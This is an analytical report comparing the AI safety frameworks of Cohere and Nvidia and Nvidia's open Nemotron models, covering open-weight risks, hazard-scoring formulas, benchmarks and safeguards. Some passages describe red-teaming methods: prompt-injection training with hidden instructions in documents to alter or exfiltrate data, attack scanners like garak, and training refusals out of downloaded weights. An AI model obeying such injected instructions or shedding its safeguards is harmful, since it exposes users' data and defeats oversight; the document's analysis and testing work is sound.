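Unlike other companies described in its framework, Cohere does not set thresholds for abilities related to nuclear weapons, biological weapons or self-replication, mainly because it considers the research on these dangers immature. It says that studies often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen or a sound method of measuring it. On biological weapons, it argues that researchers have concentrated on access to information, which is only one of the things an attacker needs, and have not systematically compared language models with the internet. Cohere prefers to base its launch decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

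This argument has some merit. A poor test can hold back a harmless model or make a company falsely confident about a dangerous one. Cohere also has limited staff, so time spent on doubtful biology tests leaves less for work on prompt injection, which attackers already use.

But the objection works better against confident predictions than against thresholds, which are conditional promises. Cohere can doubt that its models will ever help anyone make a pathogen and still decide what it would do if a good test showed that one could. Poor evidence is also a reason to gather more, and Cohere agrees that the field needs better methods, yet it doesn't commit to running dangerous-capability evaluations on its own models. It does submit its public models for outside benchmarks and red-teaming, and it works with national AI safety institutes, so someone else might notice a problem first. Even then,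 the framework doesn't specify any finding about a severe risk that would stop a launch.

Waiting until a risk is observable is reasonable when the first cases are small and the company can correct the fault. If a customer finds that the model's résumé summaries are biased, Cohere can retrain the model and release a new version. Waiting is much riskier when a harm could be enormous the first time it happens, and riskier still if the model's weights are public, because Cohere can't take them back.

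### The models that anyone can download

Cohere released Command A+, its strongest model to that point, on 20 May 2026 and published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the model. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* described the use of this licence as a first for the company. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses only about 25 billion at a time, and its most compressed version can run on two Nvidia H100 chips. The model card for that version, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, showed 86,408 downloads in one month.

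Many of those downloads may have come from businesses, but anyone can download the weights under the open licence. According to Cohere's documentation, customers who get the model from the company accept a commercial agreement that includes its usage policy.

Cohere wanted the public to have its models partly because Nick Frosst, one of its founders, thinks the people who use AI should control it, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026). He has also said that Cohere releases weights partly to get its models to consumers, since its main product is for businesses. However, the framework leaves out the risks that consumers face.

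There are good reasons to publish weights. A government or hospital with its own copy of a model can inspect it, keep data on its own systems and go on using it whatever happens to Cohere. Losing access is a practical concern, because the United States temporarily cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's latest models in June 2026. In its press release for Command A+, Cohere (2026) offered organisations "complete control over deployment".

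Anyone who wants to misuse the model also has that control. If Cohere applied its method to a downloaded copy, the likelihood ratings for malware and child sexual abuse material would have to change. Cohere rated both as unlikely because employers restrict their staff, but members of the public using the model at home don't have that restriction. The severity would stay the same, so the two harms rated least likely for businesses could become the most important ones for the public.

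Most of the safeguards would disappear as well. Cohere cannot monitor the user or close an account. The user writes the preamble, so Safety Modes are optional, and guarding weights against theft is pointless once they are published. The refusals Cohere has trained into the model would remain, but a skilled user can train them away. Even without tampering, Command A gave unsafe responses to about one in eight of the test prompts on child sexual exploitation, a harm whose severity Cohere rates as very high.

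Cohere did at least publish those results. *Command A* treats a release of open weights as a separate setting and tests for it, which is more than the framework requires. The launch post, documentation and model card for Command A+ contain no safety scores, although the launch post gives many results for reasoning, coding, translation and image tasks. In the framework, Cohere commits to publishing evaluation results, such as those from a standard bias test. It may well have run its safety tests on Command A+, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the model met the bright line.

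Cohere could also defend the release by arguing that people already had open models at least as dangerous, so one more made little difference. That may be true, but it depends on the other models on the market, regardless of what controls Cohere's customers have. The argument also fits poorly with the launch post, which claims that Command A+ outperformed other leading open models on a general index of ability.

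In a later blog post, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Cohere warned businesses that an untrusted open-weight model may leak data even when run on their own computers. On this view, a customer's controls cannot make up for every fault in a model, and the developer's testing matters too.

### Cohere's position in 2026

Cohere has not directly answered the criticism that its framework neglects severe risks. The closest it has come is Gomez's essay, in which he accuses a few dominant companies of using fear to win control over the rules. He compares them with the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 an American regulator gave three agencies official status without publishing how others could qualify. They still had no official competitors 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

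Gomez made a similar case in public that month. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported his view that a small group of companies should not be in charge of making AI safe. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) described how Gomez challenged predictions of doom at a Canadian AI conference.

Gomez's worry about who writes the rules is fair, but it has little bearing on what Cohere should promise about its own models, because a company can adopt a capability threshold without giving its competitors any power. He also agrees that AI needs guardrails and says he does not play down the risks. He warns, for example, that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". If he is right, the danger is already observable, and by Cohere's own standard it deserves fuller treatment than one line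 in a table that rates malware as unlikely.

Cohere's business has since moved closer to this risk. In November 2026 Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE, a company that builds autonomous systems to find and repair weaknesses in software. Defenders need such tools, but as Gomez wrote in his essay, the same ability can find weaknesses in somebody else's code. Magic treated a large enough fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws as a reason for strong protections. Cohere has no equivalent threshold for AISLE's systems or for any Command model that gains their abilities. A Command model could gain them, since AISLE's co-founder Stanislav Fort is joining Cohere's core model research as vice-president for AI security.

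The purchase also gives Cohere more of the expertise it would need to write a cyber threshold and test for it. The same month, Cohere announced that another AISLE founder, Jaya Baloo, had become its first chief information security officer. The team that runs the final evaluation before a launch has also gained a senior researcher. CTV News' *Cohere buys biopharma analytics firm Reliant AI* reported that Marc Bellemare, a founder of that firm, would become vice-president of modelling. Cohere should also have the money for this work, because in October Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars.

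None of this has yet led to a new framework. In February 2025 Cohere promised to update the framework as its practices developed. That December it published a general post on governance, *Building trust in AI* (2025). In 2026 its legal centre still listed the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework among its policies. The current text therefore predates Command A+, the purchase of AISLE and the Chief Scientist's departure from the post responsible for deciding when a model is safe to launch.

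## Nvidia: score each product by its use, abilities and autonomy

Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment mainly describes how the company rates all of its AI products, not only frontier models. Each product gets a risk level from 1 to 5 based on its use, its abilities and how much it does without a person's approval. The level determines how closely Nvidia checks the product before release, and frontier models are in level 5.

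The levels are a sensible way to manage many different products, but the method is less suited to severe risks. Its formula for scoring a hazard leaves out how many people could be hurt, and Nvidia defines frontier models so narrowly that its most specific promises may never apply to any model it makes.

### One method for many kinds of product

Cohere could build its framework around one kind of customer because nearly all of its products are language models for businesses. Nvidia's products are too varied for that. Its models detect objects in camera images, translate, generate video, suggest new molecules and hold conversations. Customers download some of them and use others through a website, and Nvidia builds others into robots and cars. The car business has its own safety programme, Halos. It includes a laboratory that inspects partners' software and systems against the motor industry's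 safety and cybersecurity standards, according to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*.

Simkin and colleagues argue that rigid rules are impractical at a company like Nvidia. A filter for abusive text is useless on a model that detects pedestrians, and nobody could list the required safeguards for every combination of model and use. Nvidia therefore lets engineering teams choose their own safeguards and applies more oversight to riskier products.

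That requires a way to tell which products are riskier. Many lawmakers judge risk by the amount of compute used to train a model. Nvidia considers use, capability and autonomy "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds".

For Nvidia's own purposes, this seems right. The vision system in a car takes far less compute to train than a chatbot, but its mistakes can kill people. Compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. After Magic's recent efficiency gains, for example, a threshold that once covered only its best models would now miss much better ones. Nvidia sells compute, so it has a commercial reason to dislike rules based on it, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

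Compute has the big advantage of being a number, so a regulator can ask a company how much compute it used without having to judge what the model might do. California's lawmakers used compute to decide which companies Senate Bill 53 should cover. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they excluded foundation models below a compute threshold, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. Nvidia, by contrast, is deciding how carefully to check a product it already knows well. It could still use compute as a backstop, so that a very large model got a full review even if its makers had rated it as harmless.

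### Who has to approve a product

Nvidia makes a preliminary assessment while it is designing a product. It rates the intended use, the capabilities and the autonomy separately, and the highest of these ratings becomes the product's model risk (MR) level. Nvidia gives these examples, which it does not intend as a complete list:

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
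| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, translation | Answers requests through an interface | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image and speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Health care, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
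| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, which the head of the business unit approves |
| MR5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed assessment, which an independent committee approves |

An agent here is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same situation.

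Suppose Nvidia makes a model that detects objects in photographs. If a shop uses it to count stock, the model is MR1. If a hospital uses it to track surgical instruments, it is MR3, because a mistake could injure a patient. If the shop's version starts acting on what it detects, without anyone's approval, it becomes MR5.

Taking the highest rating is a good rule, because an average would let a low score for use offset a high score for abilities. Nvidia also doesn't let a team lower the level by adding ordinary safeguards. The part of a self-driving car that recognises its surroundings stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly and has a backup, so the extra oversight continues after the team decides that everything works.

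The level can go up after release. Nvidia repeats the assessment if, for instance, it changes a component significantly or a serious hazard occurs. If a customer wants to move a transport product into defence, the product goes from MR3 to MR4, and the head of the business unit must approve the new version before release.

A team can lower a product from MR5 to MR4 by restricting its use. It must define the conditions in which the product should work (the "operational design domain"), test the product in them, and then use technical means to keep it within them. A general chatbot restricted to questions about a car's manual might qualify. Approval then passes from the committee to the head of the business unit, who also has to consider sales. That is reasonable if the restriction holds, but Nvidia sets no standard for how strong the restriction must be.

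The ratings are hardest to apply to general-purpose models. A model with "no intended industry" gets the lowest rating for use, although people can use it for anything. Its level depends mostly on how somebody describes its capabilities. A chatbot is MR2 if it is described as writing text, but MR4 if translating, summarising and programming are counted as a "wide variety" of distinct capabilities. If its makers can't list everything it does, it is MR5. The same model could therefore need either some documentation by its engineers or the approval of a committee. Nvidia acknowledges that its simple categories have "known challenges around reliability", but gives no test for choosing between them.

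Nvidia also rates molecule discovery surprisingly low, at MR3. A model that designs medicines may be able to design poisons, yet a team could release such a model without senior approval unless its use or autonomy raised its level.

Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example of an independent committee, so "independent" seems to mean independent of the team that made the product. No level requires approval from anyone outside the company.

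### The detailed assessment

The preliminary assessment also determines which parts of a longer assessment a product needs. In the full version, a team does five things:

1. It describes the product, its purpose, the people it could affect and the conditions in which it should work.
2. It identifies hazards.
3. It scores each hazard.
4. It chooses safeguards.
5. It scores the hazards again to estimate how much risk remains, and records the results in the model card.

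Engineers do this alongside the design work. For each requirement they write, they plan a test to check that the finished product meets it. This works best for products with a narrow purpose. The makers of a car camera, for example, can list the kinds of road, weather and light it will encounter and collect test images of each. Nvidia considers general-purpose models difficult to assess because no one can list every conversation a chatbot will have.

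To help teams find hazards, Nvidia keeps a collection of known ones drawn from market data, consultations and public databases of AI incidents. Stelling and colleagues considered this one of the better systems for tracking risks among the twelve companies they studied. But an incident database contains only harms that have already happened. Nvidia recognises this limit and says it will also stress-test frontier models against "extreme but plausible scenarios".

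### How Nvidia scores a hazard

Nvidia multiplies the likelihood of a hazard by its severity and its "observability", and breaks these down as follows:

**risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
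| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Harms that are hard to notice or predict get higher scores because people have less chance to stop them. Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

This resembles failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method that multiplies ratings for how often a fault occurs, how bad its effects are and how hard it is to detect. The important difference is that Nvidia's "severity" rating measures how long a hazard lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not how much damage it does.

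For example, a model might help someone make a pathogen that causes a pandemic. The probability of this is very low (1). The effects are permanent (2) and arrive rapidly (1). The misuse is hard to detect (1) and could come from anyone at any time, so it counts as random (2). The score is 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 9.

A chatbot that is often rude scores nearly three times as high as the pandemic. The probability is high (4). Each insult lasts only a moment (0.5) but arrives instantly (2). It is easy to detect (0.5) but happens at random (2). The score is 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25.

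Changing the individual ratings, which are debatable, wouldn't help, because a hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, however many people it kills. The rude chatbot therefore scores higher than every very unlikely catastrophe. The closest Nvidia comes to measuring scale is the word "localised", which it uses to describe how predictable a hazard is.

The frequency rating gives rare hazards a lot of weight. It runs only from 1 to 4, so a daily hazard counts for just four times as much as one that might happen once in a century. Nvidia could correct the ranking by adding an equally crude rating for the number of victims. If one victim counted as 1 and millions counted as 3, the chatbot would stay at 25 and the pandemic would rise to 27.

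Nvidia's example of how to record a score also contains a mistake. It gives a starting score of 49 to a model that spreads disinformation when given a malicious prompt, but no combination of values in Nvidia's table produces 49. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. A score of 49 would be possible if some factors could have a value of 1.5, since 4 × 3.5 × 3.5 = 49, so the example may come from an earlier version of the scale.

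The example then applies three safeguards, which together reduce the score to 5. A filter blocks malicious prompts, a limit on the number of requests slows the spread, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. Even if the starting score was really 48, they could reduce it to 5 only if the filter was very effective, cutting the frequency from the highest rating to the lowest. The example is only a template, but it shows how far a team could reduce a score by being optimistic about one safeguard.

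Nvidia has a reasonable defence of the formula. It says that the exact size of a score "does not provide much insight", and that the scores are for comparing hazards and choosing safeguards. A frontier model goes to MR5 and gets a full review whatever its hazards score. Nvidia stress-tests it for extreme dangers and sends the assessment to a committee, which could refuse to approve the model because of a pandemic risk with a score of 9.

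This means that a dangerous frontier model should get attention even if its score is low. But the scores are still a poor way to compare hazards, which is what Nvidia wants them for. A team that used them to divide its time would work on rudeness before pandemics. The scores also give the committee little help, because Nvidia sets no score above which it will refuse to release a product. The Seoul commitments ask companies to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and Nvidia could easily have done this by setting a maximum score for the risk that remains after safeguards.

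### Which models Nvidia counts as frontier models

Nvidia defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The Seoul definition also covers models that match the most advanced ones.

The Seoul commitments would cover an Nvidia model exactly as good as the best in the world, but because of the missing word, it wouldn't be a frontier model by Nvidia's definition. Nvidia would also struggle to apply the definition before a release, because the most advanced models may include some that other companies have kept private.

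The definition makes Nvidia's duties depend on how capable its competitors' models are. Suppose Nvidia trains a model that can help with serious cyberattacks. Its promises for frontier models apply if no other model is as capable, but not if a competitor has just released a slightly better one, even though Nvidia's model is equally dangerous in both cases. Stelling and colleagues raise a related worry that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, one company that lowers its standards can make lower standards acceptable for the rest.

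Simkin and colleagues say that frontier models are "not currently under development" at Nvidia. That was very probably true in August 2025, at least by Nvidia's definition, which few companies could meet at any one time. Nvidia has since become more ambitious. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition with Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab and others to advance "open, frontier-level foundation models", beginning with a model that members will develop together on Nvidia's computers. "Frontier-level" suggests a model about as good as the best. If the coalition succeeds, the model could be a frontier model under the Seoul commitments without being one under Nvidia's framework.

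The framework is not consistent about this, however. In the section on risk levels, Nvidia uses "frontier models" as another name for MR5 and puts a model there if it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities or a high level of autonomy. Many models fit that description without being the best in the world. This broader definition is much better for safety, because less capable models can still be dangerous. Under it, a general-purpose model a year behind the leaders could need a detailed assessment and a committee's approval.

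It is less clear whether such a model would also get the protections in the next part of the framework, which apply when a model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models". Nvidia could resolve this by using the Seoul definition or by applying those protections to everything in MR5.

### What Nvidia promises for frontier models

Nvidia lists four hazards that frontier models may present:

- cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
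- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and influence operations
- discrimination on a large scale

Nvidia's list is broader than Magic's in some ways. It includes chemical weapons, manipulation and, like Cohere's framework, discrimination. It leaves out the automation of AI research, models that copy themselves and models that deceive their developers. The autonomy rating makes up for some of these omissions, since an agent that acts without approval is assigned to MR5. But that rating describes what Nvidia has built the product to do, so it wouldn't reveal that a model could copy itself to another server if someone asked it to.

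Nvidia names the four dangers but doesn't set a capability threshold for any of them, so it's unclear how much help a model would have to give before the company required stronger protections. Magic at least described a model that makes it ten times cheaper to find unknown software flaws.

If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia promises to "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and protect the weights with rigorous security. It also promises to restrict customers' ability to retrain the model in NeMo Customizer, its service for adapting models to particular jobs, unless safeguards are in place. Without safeguards, a customer could train the model on dangerous material or teach it to stop refusing harmful requests.

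Both promises are useful, and the one on weights takes effect early enough to prevent theft before release. But Nvidia doesn't explain what has to happen before it lifts the "initial" restriction. The retraining promise covers only Nvidia's own service. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model with other software, so the promise would have little effect on a frontier model that Nvidia released openly.

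Nvidia says it has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Separate risk teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches. This is a stronger check than Cohere's, where the executive in charge of the models makes the final decision. METR counts Nvidia among the companies with conditions for halting development. That seems generous, because "when necessary" doesn't specify any test result that would require a pause. Magic's promise to halt is much easier to check because it depends on a coding score.

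Nvidia describes more options for after it releases a model. It could give a new model to a small group first, check the identity of heavy users, block people who try to misuse it, return to an earlier version or warn other developers through its security bulletin. As a last resort, it could withdraw the model. It also describes regular emergency drills. Nvidia says it "can" do most of these things, but doesn't commit to doing them in any particular case. Many require Nvidia to control access to the model, so they wouldn't work on downloaded copies.

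### Tests and tools

Nvidia names several public benchmarks that could give early warning of dangerous abilities:

| Benchmark | What Nvidia would use it for |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, FEVER, GLUE | False or misleading content |
| BBQ, BOLD | Biased language |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge |
| MBPP | Writing code, if adapted to look for malicious code |
| MoleculeNet | Possibly, the ability to generate toxic compounds |
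| ARC | Abilities beyond those Nvidia intended, if adapted |
| AILuminate | A broad range of risks |

This is a weak set of tests for severe risks, as Nvidia partly admits when it writes that few public benchmarks measure them directly. GLUE is a general test of language understanding, and a model that does well on it can still mislead people. MBPP consists of basic programming problems, and solving them is very different from breaking into a power grid. WMDP is the most relevant, because its questions cover knowledge that could help someone attack computers or make biological and chemical weapons. But the questions are multiple-choice, so they can't show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help. Nvidia sets no score on any of these tests that would lead it to act.

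Nvidia adds red-teaming by human experts, who attack both the model and each of its filters. It also interviews engineers, who may notice something worrying before a formal test detects it. To save compute, it accepts rough results while a model is changing quickly. A test with 50% confidence is enough to see a trend, but results for the model card need 95 to 99% confidence.

The framework is strongest on practical tools, several of which Nvidia gives away. One is garak, a program that sends a language model a large number of known attacks and records which ones work. Volunteers add new attacks as people discover them. Nvidia treats garak as a "highest-priority assessment" before a release. Testers can run it again after every change to a model, and it covers far more attacks than they could try by hand.

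Garak measures how easily someone can make a model misbehave, not how much harm the model could then do. A weak model that obeys every malicious request may be less dangerous than a highly capable one that obeys one in a thousand. Nvidia would also need dangerous-capability evaluations to tell these cases apart.

NeMo Guardrails is a set of filters that a developer can put around a language model. They work at several points:

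- Input filters can reject or rewrite a user's request before the model sees it.
- Dialogue controls can replace the model's reply with a prepared one.
- Retrieval filters check documents that the model is about to read.
- Execution filters check what goes into and comes out of any tools it uses.
- Output filters can block or change the answer.

If an attacker gets past one filter, another may still catch the problem. Nvidia also uses more than one filter for Cosmos, its family of models that generate video. One filter blocks harmful prompts, and another blocks harmful video and blurs faces.

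These tools probably do more for everyday safety than the scoring formula does, and they also help companies that use other developers' models. But they are separate from the model, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Nvidia accepts that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once a model is available for download.

### What has changed since the first version

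The current text applies from August 2025, and Nvidia published no list of changes with it. METR's two reviews of the published frameworks give some idea of what changed. In March 2025, METR credited Nvidia with three of the nine elements it looks for: protection of model weights, safeguards on release and a plan to update the policy. In December, it credited Nvidia with two more: conditions for halting development, and accountability.

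This may be progress by Nvidia, or METR may only have read the document differently. Between the same two reviews, METR also began to credit Cohere with safeguards on release, although Cohere had not changed its framework. The passage about pausing development could have been in Nvidia's first version too.

The parts that METR described or quoted in March have hardly changed. The first version also rated products by use, capabilities and autonomy, and listed the same four hazards. Its promises on weights and retraining had the same wording and were on the same page, which suggests that Nvidia has added or removed little in the pages before them.

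Under the European Union's Code of Practice, companies should give each framework update a version number and explain what changed and why. California's law requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks every year and to justify any important change within 30 days. Neither rule necessarily applies to Nvidia, but a short list of changes would take almost no effort and would show whether the promise to pause was new.

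Nvidia says it will review its framework regularly but doesn't say how often. At the start of December 2026, 16 months after the current version took effect, there was no sign of a newer one. The statement that Nvidia has no frontier models under development most needs updating, because Nvidia wrote it before forming a coalition to build one.

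## How Nvidia's open Nemotron models compare with its framework

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open-weight language models. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June 2026. It is too weak to be a frontier model by Nvidia's definition, but it fits the description of MR5, the highest of Nvidia's five risk levels. The framework requires a detailed risk assessment and a committee's approval for a model at that level. Nvidia's technical report on Ultra mentions neither, and it reports no test of whether the model could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

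### The Nemotron family

Ultra completed the third generation of Nemotron models, and Nvidia has since added several smaller ones:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | By April 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
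| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | By December 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | Planned for mid-December 2026 | 8 billion | – |
| Nemotron 4 Super | Planned for early 2027 | – | – |

Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Blakeman, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that each expert layer in Ultra has 512 experts and uses 22 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only a tenth of the model's parameters, so the model takes much less computation to train and run than its size suggests.

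Nvidia first trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens of text. The largest share was web pages, and the rest included code, mathematics, academic papers and legal documents. Nvidia then trained it on worked examples, many of them generated by other developers' open models, including models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and OpenAI. It also used reinforcement learning to improve Ultra's reasoning and its work as an agent.

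Besides the weights, Nvidia published its training recipes, its reinforcement learning environments and a lot of its data, including 173 billion tokens of recent code. It also released a base version of Ultra, which has not had the later training that taught the finished model to refuse harmful requests.

Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning under OpenMDW-1.1, the Linux Foundation's permissive licence for AI models. Bolt has the same licence. Simkin and colleagues count licences among Nvidia's safeguards because a licence can forbid certain uses. But someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence, and Nvidia would struggle to detect a breach on a computer it doesn't control.

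### Why Nvidia gives its models away

Nvidia's main public argument for its open models is that they give organisations control. Briski, its vice-president for open models, writes that organisations can adapt the models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. The slogan at Nvidia's Washington conference in December 2026 was "own your own intelligence", according to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026). Briski told the conference that open models were essential to American leadership, according to *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

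Nvidia also promotes open AI as a way to improve cyber defences, and formed an alliance with several other businesses in July 2026 to do so, according to *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness* (Saran, 2026).

Nvidia also has a commercial motive for releasing open models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) describes a free package for scientists as a loss leader that steers demand towards Nvidia's hardware. Ultra's design fits this explanation. Nvidia compressed the model into a 4-bit number format that its Blackwell chips handle natively. Even this version takes up about 330 gigabytes, so a customer needs several expensive chips to run it.

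The commercial motive doesn't make the other arguments wrong, but Nvidia profits when more people run its models, so limiting who can download them would reduce its profits as well as its goodwill.

### How capable Ultra is

Nvidia compared Ultra with six other open models under the same settings. These are some of its results, with two of the six for comparison:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
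|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 56.4 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 70.7 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 87.0 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 26.7 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Avoiding made-up answers | 78.7 | 67.1 | 2.8 |

Ultra is a good open model but not the best. Of the seven models compared, it scored lowest on SWE-bench Verified and highest on avoiding made-up answers. Its main attraction is that it produces long answers up to about six times as fast as some rivals.

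Ultra is well behind the strongest closed models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Ultra scored 26.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 34.5. V4 Pro did far worse than GPT-6 Astra on Magic's set of mathematics problems. The two tests cover different subjects, but they leave little doubt that Ultra neither matches nor exceeds the most advanced models. It therefore falls outside both the Seoul definition of frontier AI and Nvidia's narrower one.

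A general ranking can understate what an open model can do after further training. Lila Sciences, a biotechnology company, retrained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to design recipes for quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals. According to 24/7 Wall St., the retrained model reached 61% accuracy and beat GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's definition compares general-purpose models, so it would not cover a model that led the world only in a narrow and dangerous subject.

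### Where Ultra falls on Nvidia's scale

Nvidia rates a product's use, capabilities and autonomy separately, and the highest of the three is the product's overall rating. Ultra is not intended for a particular industry, so it gets the lowest rating for use.

Ultra's capabilities are harder to rate. In Nvidia's framework, "text generation" is MR2, a wide variety of distinct capabilities is MR4, and a wide variety of undefined capabilities is MR5. Ultra writes software, searches the web, analyses companies' finances, prepares office documents and solves olympiad mathematics problems, so MR2 is clearly too low.

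MR5 seems right because Nvidia wanted Ultra to do well at tasks the company had not specifically planned for. Blakeman and colleagues set aside two benchmarks, ran them only once, after the model was finished, and presented the good results as evidence that the model's skills carry over to unseen work. That makes it difficult to argue that Nvidia had defined everything the model can do.

The autonomy rating also points to MR5. Nvidia describes Ultra as ideal for "long-running autonomous agentic tasks". An autonomous agent with human oversight would be MR4, but Nvidia can't guarantee oversight because the customer builds the software that determines whether a person approves each action.

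Nvidia could reply that Ultra isn't an agent. Simkin and colleagues treat a model file as a component that needs other software to become a complete system. This argument could lower the autonomy rating, but the capability rating would still be at least MR4.

Ultra should stay at MR5 because Nvidia can't lower it to MR4 by restricting its use. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove any restriction around them.

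Nvidia may have carried out the detailed assessment and obtained the committee's approval. It says it stores the results of its assessments in model cards, so their absence from the technical report doesn't prove that it skipped the assessment. Still, the report runs to about 50 pages and covers details such as unstable training runs and container loading times, so it could easily have included the risk level and the name of the committee.

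### Safety training and Nvidia's own tests

Nvidia did train Ultra to behave safely. It started with 45,000 English examples of how to respond to sensitive requests and translated them into six languages. It then translated each one back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much. The final set had about 135,000 examples.

It also trained a specialised model to resist prompt injection and used that model to train Ultra. In each exercise, a user made a harmless request that required the model to read a document, such as a support ticket or a patient's notes. The document contained a hidden instruction to do something else, such as change data or send it to an attacker. The model passed if it didn't follow the hidden instruction.

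To make the attacks harder, Nvidia used Nemotron 3 Super to rewrite each one until it worked on Nemotron 3 Nano. This is a clever way to produce many attacks with little effort, but Nano is an easy target. It uses only 3.2 billion parameters per token (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025), so an attack that works on it may pose little challenge to a model 17 times its size.

Blakeman and colleagues describe the training in detail but don't report how often the finished model resists such attacks or refuses harmful requests, so readers can't tell how well the training worked.

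The evaluation results for Ultra include only two of the framework's ten public benchmarks, MBPP and ARC. The base version scored 86% on MBPP and 97% on ARC, but Nvidia would have to adapt both tests to detect dangers. The results don't include WMDP, the most relevant of the ten, or Nvidia's own scanner, garak.

Ultra's benchmark scores gave Nvidia good reason to look for dangerous abilities, though they don't prove that the model is dangerous. Its 89% on LiveCodeBench is far above the 50% at which Magic promised to start testing for severe risks, and its 87% on GPQA shows considerable knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics.

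### What Scale AI found

Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) gives safety results for the newer 3.5 models. Scale AI is a partner of Nvidia and sells the retraining it describes, so it benefits from showing that Nemotron is good and that the retraining improves it. The results are still useful, and some are unflattering to Nvidia.

Scale AI paired each request that a model should decline with a similar one that it should complete, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. It tested the models, retrained them and tested them again:

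| Test | Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score on adversarial prompts about national security and public safety (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Declines to sort job candidates by religion, immigration status or age | Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Resists hidden instructions meant to waste computing power | Bolt | 47% | 93% |

The result on job candidates is the most worrying. Large-scale discrimination is one of four hazards that Nvidia lists for frontier models, yet Bolt complied with more than 90% of requests to discriminate. The retrained version still completed 99.8% of the lawful hiring tasks, and each round of retraining took little computing power, so Nvidia could probably have fixed much of the problem before releasing the model.

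The first row comes closest to the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. Its benchmark, FORTRESS, tests whether a model gives harmful answers. In one example request from Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), an analyst asks how to cause an accident at a chemical plant and presents the question as a training exercise. Even before retraining, Lightning and Super VL gave fewer harmful responses than comparable open models from DeepSeek and Zhipu.

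That is a good sign, but a test of refusals has limited value for an open model, because users can train the refusals away. Nvidia would learn more by removing them itself and then measuring how much the model could help an attacker. Neither Scale AI's results nor the technical report on Ultra includes such a test.

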